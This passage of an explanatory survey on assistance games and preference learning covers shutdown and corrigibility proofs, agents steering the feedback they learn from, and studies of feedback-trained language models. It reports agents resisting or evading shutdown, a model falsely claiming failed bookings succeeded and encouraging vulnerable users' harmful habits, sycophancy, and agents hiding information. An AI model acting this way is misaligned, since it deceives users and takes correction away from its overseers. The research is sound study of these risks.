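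The best rule is to treat when the probability of a heart attack is at least c, where c is the badness of treating someone unnecessarily and 1 − c is the badness of missing a heart attack. A doctor who starts treating at 10% therefore considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad. An observer can find c by looking for the probability at which the doctor's decisions change. The number of decisions needed is proportional to

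1 / (density of cases near c × required precision)

Ten times as many decisions make the estimate ten times as precise. But if every case is clear-cut, no cases fall near c, so the observer can never find it.

The method can still work for some doctors who decide imperfectly, such as those who ignore part of the medical record. Under certain conditions, the observer can recover c without knowing which part they ignore. But the method can't correct every error. A doctor may treat patients whose true risk is 10% because he believes it is 30%, and the observer would mistake this misjudgement for a strong fear of missing heart attacks.

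Laidlaw and Russell also assume that a right decision is better than a wrong one. This normative assumption excludes the doctor who wants patients to die, so their result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's. The result shows how much an observer can learn after making a modest assumption, and suggests that an agent should pay most attention to people's close calls.

Another approach is to model the causes of people's errors. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models someone who acts sensibly on a faulty memory, like a person who looks for their phone in unlikely places because they have forgotten where they used it. The assistant considers several levels of forgetfulness and, for each one, many versions of what the person might remember. After each move the person makes, the assistant gives more weight to the versions that predicted that move.

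In a simulated maze, the method identified how forgetful the walker was in fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could then learn when to give a hint and when to recommend a move. This also helps with deference, since someone who stops an agent because they have forgotten something may need a reminder and can then decide again. But the assistant knew the maze and the general form of the forgetting in advance. With a real person, it would first have to work out that memory was the problem.

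### An error the person can't correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the agent's own reward function may be wrong. The agent chooses between a safe option, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the agent calculates the risky option's value when θ = 1 as 54 instead of −50.

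The faulty agent prefers the risky option at both values of θ, so nothing the person teaches it about θ can change its choice. This leads to disaster in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The result is never higher than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. An off switch doesn't help if the agent decides for itself whether to obey it.

The earlier proofs don't cover this agent because they assume that its belief about θ is correct given the evidence. Carey also found a way for a faulty agent to pass Milli and colleagues' test. Suppose the agent can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It sees the person choose that action every time, predicts the choice perfectly, and then performs the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the agent passes the test but never shuts down.

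If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown order, the average rises to 0.9. The person orders the safe option, and stops the agent if it does something else. But this works only if the agent can't avoid the switch. Carey considered rewarding the agent for shutting down, and found that a large reward made even a sound agent shut down and do nothing useful. He also tried matching the reward to what the agent expected to earn by continuing. The agent then avoided the switch if doing so brought even a slight gain, but not if it brought a slight loss.

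### When there is nothing left to learn

If deference comes from uncertainty, it should disappear when the agent finishes learning. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this objection and adds that the agent may resist much earlier.

Suppose an agent has narrowed the person's goal to two equally likely possibilities. Pursuing the right one is worth 1 and pursuing the wrong one is worth 0, so choosing either, or any mixture, is worth 0.5 on average. If the agent shuts down, people will pursue the right goal themselves, less effectively, and achieve 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 from guessing. But the agent can also refuse to shut down, watch people until it knows which goal is right, and then achieve 1. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain, even if it never tampers with evidence.

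The refusal benefits the person if one of the two goals is right, but it is dangerous if both are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical agent that has concluded that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. It asks which colour they like, and once they say red, it no longer needs them.

The same article reports an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had raised the objection. Russell replied that an agent could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given every better possibility a probability of zero. With a broader starting belief, it would stay cautious, ask permission and keep observing. He added that if the agent's errors lost people no more than 0.1% of the possible benefit, they would still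 probably do far better than they could alone.

Yudkowsky answered that the agent stops exploring once it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, which may be far from what people want. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the disagreement seems to be about whether an agent can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

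The evidence on this point favours Yudkowsky, at least for the methods described here. A broader belief helps with missing features, as Milli and colleagues found, but it also allows more explanations of the same behaviour. The agent's model of the human determines which explanation it accepts, and the agent can't tell from the data if that explanation is wrong. A small gap in the model also doesn't guarantee a small loss. Hadfield-Menell gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete description of someone's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses. Designers therefore can't assume that their learned θ is within 0.1%, though this doesn't show that every learned θ will be disastrous.

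Designers might instead give the agent doubts that no evidence can remove. Arbital argues that this fails too, because the agent would treat the average of its remaining possibilities as a fixed goal. It would also have no reason to listen to anyone, because nothing people do, including pressing the switch, would give it evidence about which possibility is true.

Uncertainty that keeps returning is a more promising way to keep the agent deferring. The assistant that was 97% sure of someone's favourite meal was only 63% sure after a year in which their tastes might have changed. At 97% it would overrule a person who is right 80% of the time, but at 63% it would defer to them. This works only for preferences that the agent expects to change.

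### Deference as a rule of its own

The remaining option is to make the agent obey a stop order even when it calculates that continuing is better. This loses some benefit when the agent is right. In the earlier example, an agent that waits at 0.9 confidence loses 0.10 per decision if its belief is sound and gains 0.30 if the action is really a coin toss. The rule is therefore worthwhile if more than a quarter of such confident judgements are really coin tosses.

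The case for the rule is much stronger when mistakes do more harm. Suppose a bad action is worth −10 and the agent is 99% confident, so its own calculation favours acting. Deferring loses 0.118 if the agent's belief is sound, and gains 3.9 if the action is equally likely to be good or bad. The rule is then worth following if at least 3% of these judgements are faulty. In the toddler's case, the agent would need to defer to someone else, because the toddler's decisions are little better than chance.

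Carey proposes a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can verify on its own, without having to get the whole reward function and starting belief right. The module must be able to override the agent's actions, and the agent must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. Carey thought such a system was quite feasible to describe, but left the design unfinished.

*The shutdown problem* (2024) shows why the incentive is hard to get right. An ideal agent would shut down when someone pressed its shutdown button, would not try to prevent or cause the press, and would otherwise pursue its goals competently. The paper proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even if they have to give something up to do so.

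## Can the agent change the preferences or feedback it learns from?

An agent that gains by controlling its shutdown button may also gain by controlling the answers it learns from. When an agent learns a goal while pursuing it, its score depends on the goal it ends up learning. If one answer would give it an easier goal, it can score higher by getting that answer than by finding out what the person wants. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*.

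### Which parent to ask

In their main example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent, whose answer becomes the child's goal. Banking is the easier career, so the child earns 10 if the goal is to be a banker and 1 if it is to be a doctor. Whether the child can steer the lesson depends on what the parents would say:

| The parents' answers | Type of learning |
|---|---|
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |
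| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents always agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |

Learning is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the goal it will learn on average. In the first row, a child who knows the parents' views picks a career by choosing which parent to ask. Learning is *unriggable* if that average stays the same whatever the agent does. It is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts that the agent can't change, so asking only reveals those facts.

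In the middle row, each parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker", so the child can't change the average by choosing which parent to ask. But when the parents disagree, that choice still decides the goal. If the mother would say "banker" and the father wouldn't, asking her would make banking certainly right, while asking him in the same world would make it certainly wrong, so the child isn't discovering a fact.

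An agent can gain a lot by influencing which goal it learns, even when the learning is unriggable. Suppose a coin flip decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the flip, the agent can choose to change the goal to a win for the other colour, while still playing the colour the coin picks. Either way, the goal is equally likely to be a win for white or for black, so the learning is unriggable. The agent should still make the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

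Riggable learning can also lead an agent to do something that is worse by every goal it might have. If asking the mother brought a penalty of 1 under both goals, the child in the first row would still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available to a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with unriggable learning never takes a certain loss like this. With riggable learning, some relabelling of the goals would always make it do so.

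### Why nobody can steer the evidence about a fixed fact

Uninfluenceable learning works like Bayesian updating. In the two-meal example, the answer to one question moves the agent's belief from 0.70 to either 0.90 or 0.37. These outcomes have probabilities 0.62 and 0.38, so the average belief after the answer is 0.56 + 0.14 = 0.70. A more reliable question would spread the possible beliefs further apart, but their average would still be 0.70.

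The general argument has the same form. If the goal R depends only on the world, then

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | history)

where the sum is over possible worlds. Averaged over everything the agent might observe, P(world | history) equals the probability the agent gave that world at the start, whatever it does. The average of P(R | history) is therefore fixed too, so uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable.

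Assistance games have this property because θ is fixed from the beginning and the person's behaviour is only evidence about it. But the agent computes the average with its own human model. Suppose a person says yes to every question out of politeness, and the agent assumes that answers are right 80% of the time however it words the question. Asking "Would you like A?" will raise its belief in A to 0.90, and asking "Would you like B?" will lower it to 0.37. The agent's wording therefore determines what it learns, even though it has no plan to steer the answer.

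As a partial converse, any unriggable process has the same average results as some uninfluenceable one, given a large enough set of possible worlds. This is only partly reassuring, because the uninfluenceable version may need strange goals. Matching the middle row of the table, for example, requires goals such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

### The letter that would have been in the envelope

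Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy with an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone put in the envelope an hour ago can't affect that goal, but an agent told to pursue whatever the envelope contains in an hour can put in a goal of its own. They would instead tell the agent to pursue the goal that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a letter and put it in the envelope, but that letter is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

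Designers can apply this to any learning process by choosing a default policy and having the agent pursue the goal it would have learned by following that policy. The agent's real actions can then give it evidence about that goal but can't change it.

The experiment used a small grid. The father was one square from the agent, the mother was two squares away on the other side, and the rewards for banking and medicine were nearby. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The default policy was to go to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's goal was whatever she would say. The ordinary agent took its goal from whichever parent it asked first. Until then, it gave the two goals equal weight.

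| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent, by its own score | Ordinary agent, by the mother's goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoided both parents because it could count the banker's reward at half value as long as it didn't ask. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer.

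The mother's answer was right in this test only because the designers had made asking her the default. So the results show that the remedy removes the incentive to steer, but not that it finds the right goal. Designers also have to define in advance what counts as "asking" and as a "parent", and the agent has to work out what would have happened under a policy it isn't following. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for anyone who also wants people to be able to correct a running agent.

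### Which self should the agent serve?

The envelope also fixes the agent's goal as what the person would have wanted without the agent, which may not suit someone the agent has helped to change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) allows θ to change over time and the agent's actions to affect how it changes. Even an agent that knew every past and future θ would then have to decide which one to use to evaluate each outcome.

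If a person values tea at 0.7 a morning and coffee at 0.3, but would value coffee at 0.8 after drinking it for 30 mornings, is a year of coffee better than a year of tea?

- By their initial preferences, coffee is worse by 0.4 every morning, or 146 over the year.
- By their preferences on each morning, coffee loses 12 in the first month and gains 33.5 afterwards, so it is better by 21.5.
- By their final preferences, coffee is better by 0.1 every morning, or 36.5, including the month when they didn't enjoy it.

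The second and third standards give the agent a reason to change people. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later exposure at 100. An agent that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

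Judging by the initial self avoids this, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences, the agent will try to keep him one. The agent also still has an incentive to change people. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

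Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each failed in at least one of their examples:

| What the agent maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Reward as the person judges it at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Reward as the final self judges it | Earlier objections don't count at all |
| Reward as the initial self judges it | It can lock people in or make later selves miserable |
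| Reward by the preferences people would have had without the agent | It gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still favour unwanted influence |
| Reward at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often leaves the agent with little to do |
| Immediate reward only | It weakens the agent and still permits some manipulation |
| Reward as one "correct" self judges it | Someone has to decide which self is correct |
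| A plan that every self finds at least as good as having no agent | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are closest to the first row, because each click records what someone wants at that moment. Standard RLHF resembles the second row, because evaluators judge a response after it has affected them.

Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't solve the problem. A short horizon rules out slow persuasion and leaves less time for later gains to make up for an early loss. But clickbait gains attention immediately and loses trust later, and only an agent with a longer horizon can take that loss into account. In a simple class of problems where the person has two possible selves, a long enough horizon provably always favours changing the person if the changed self would give higher rewards on average.

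The last row is their own proposal. A plan qualifies only if, for every θ the person might come to have,

expected reward of the plan, judged by θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing, judged by θ

Among those plans, the agent picks one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every self welcomes, which might include good teaching. But it rules out the year of coffee, because the initial self would object. In Bob's case, it leaves only doing nothing.

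A better formula may not help, because the same numbers can fit very different situations. Bob's ratings could also be those of a child who hates a first reading lesson and then loves books. Carroll and colleagues point out that retelling the example this way can make the influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right objective.

### Evidence from recommenders

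Recommenders may influence people's preferences, since they can affect what people see every day. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) cites two earlier studies in which recommenders acquired incentives to shift people's preferences. Both used simulated users, so they are evidence that the incentive exists, not of how much any live service has changed people's tastes. That is difficult to measure because tastes change anyway, and clicks from people who use a recommender can't show how their preferences would have developed without it.

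### Training a model to win approval

Williams and colleagues tested the effects of training a language model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters and used other language models to simulate the users. In one setting, users asked for support with a harmful habit. In another, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error.

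Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use when the simulated user wanted encouragement, and it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Similar behaviour appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic for the conversations about harmful habits. So the researchers made only 2% of the users in those conversations vulnerable. The model learned to identify the vulnerable users from their background information and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

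Training on approval can favour harmful behaviour even if only a small minority of users reward it. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and the rest approve only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets approval 98% of the time, while one that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets approval every time. Training therefore favours the second model, and the harm to the 2% barely changes an average over all users.

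The safeguards were only partly effective. Mixing in safety examples, even when they made up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the agent stopped lying and began talking people out of booking, which is harder to detect.

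Because no real people took part in these experiments, they show what this kind of training can produce but not how often it happens in commercial products. OpenAI had a related problem with real users the following year. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

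The GPT‑4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that its changes weakened the main reward signal. Since OpenAI made more than one change, the ratings may not have been the only cause of the flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but by Carroll and colleagues' argument, it could also reward slower kinds of influence.

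### Agreement in more recent models

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it shouldn't. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues reported that people nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers higher and trusted that model more. An agent that learned from those ratings would infer that its sycophantic answers were helping.

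Users are often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to invite such agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

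So the notes that help an assistant serve a particular person can also make it more likely to tell them what they want to hear. But the messages and profiles were synthetic, and the researchers caution that the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

They also looked for the cause in three sets of human comparisons and found only a weak preference for agreeable responses. In the set with the largest gap, people preferred the more agreeable response 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

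*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes sycophancy more to training. It notes that sycophancy often increases after training on preferences, and proposes how flaws in human feedback could cause this. The two findings are compatible, because optimisation can turn a weak preference into a strong tendency. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of comparisons in that set. A reward model that explained this by agreeableness alone would score that response 0.35 higher. With the pull towards the original model set at λ = 0.1, the best policy would then multiply the odds of the more agreeable response by exp(3.5), or about 35.

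Developers can also introduce the problem by accident when a language model does the judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning agreement. Its instructions for "social harmony" rewarded responses that avoided correcting users even when the users were factually wrong. The researchers then trained a small model with 20 such sets of instructions. Its inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9%, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. They had picked the 20 values because these seemed likely to cause the problem, and values picked at random had mixed effects.

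### Hiding information to help

The booking agent hid its failure because its score depended on what the user believed. An agent that shares the person's goals lacks that motive but may have other reasons to hide things. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which neither the person nor the agent sees everything. In the paper, an action *interferes* with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effects and reward but shown the person more.

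An agent may interfere to pass on something that only it knows. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of a program. The agent knows which versions will work on their computer but has no way to say so. Its best plan is to remove the versions that won't work from the list. A person who knows that the agent does this learns more from the short list than from the full one.

If the agent has no private information, or can send messages freely, at least one optimal plan doesn't hide anything in this way. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so the researchers expect even assistants that can send text to have an incentive to hide things.

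A second reason is to find out what the person wants. Suppose the person is choosing between two general-purpose computers, and the agent can make one of them look like a graphics machine. The person's choice then reveals which type they prefer, which helps the agent with later decisions. This incentive disappears if the agent and the person can communicate freely, or if the person is willing to use their choice as a signal.

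The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, so a noisily rational person with β = 1 picks it 98% of the time. With the manual, they pick it 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. On average, their choices are worth 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

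That gain comes entirely from the assumed form of people's errors, and the researchers didn't test it on people. They simulated a person choosing among five products, some of which the agent could hide. When the person chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding all but one, even though the person had more information than the agent. An agent that models someone's judgement as poor can therefore take a decision away from them without openly overruling them.

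Emmons and colleagues call this interference instead of deception because a person who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. But few people know their assistant's policy in that much detail, and to those who don't, the fake graphics machine is a false statement.

Shared goals can also make an agent more open. In another of their examples, an agent installs software that has a 50% chance of working, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. If the agent turns on error reporting, the person runs the experiment only when it will succeed, for an average of 0.5. Without error reporting, their best choice is not to run it, which gives 0. This agent reveals its failures because its reward depends on whether the experiment works, not on whether the person is pleased with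 the installation.

### Exposure, persuasion and manipulation

Researchers disagree about how to separate acceptable influence from manipulation. One approach compares people with how they would have developed without the agent, and treats any difference as influence to avoid. That would rule out successful teaching and therapy, and it is hard to define "without the agent" for a service people already use every day. A second approach accepts a change only if every version of the person would welcome it, but often no change meets that standard. A third relies on what the person would want if they were better informed or less biased. Someone has to decide what counts as an improvement, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers still dispute which changes in values are legitimate.

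We could also judge an agent by how it changes a person's preferences. Suppose three agents each turn a tea drinker into a contented coffee drinker. The first uses exposure, offering a cup of coffee and leaving the tea on the table. The second uses honest persuasion, saying truthfully that many people come to like coffee after a few weeks. The third uses manipulation, falsely claiming that the tea has run out. The person's final preference and satisfaction are the same in all three cases, so we can't use them to distinguish the methods.

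The agent's explanation of its motives is also unreliable. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models reason before answering, the models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's well-being.

The cases do differ in whether the person could see what the agent was doing and refuse. Emmons and colleagues similarly suggest that assistants could disclose when they are withholding information and let the user override this. Such a rule is easier to apply than one that depends on choosing the correct self. But it is incomplete, because an agent can mislead by selecting which true facts to share, and a recommender can shift someone's tastes even if they are free to skip everything it shows them.

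The person's own wishes about being changed can fill part of that gap. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. Her first request doesn't prove that the second is a mistake, since people are entitled to change their minds. But the assistant can remind her of what she said and why, and ask whether she still wants the order. If it has since been soothing her worries about her health because she gave it better ratings when it did, it should tell her that too.
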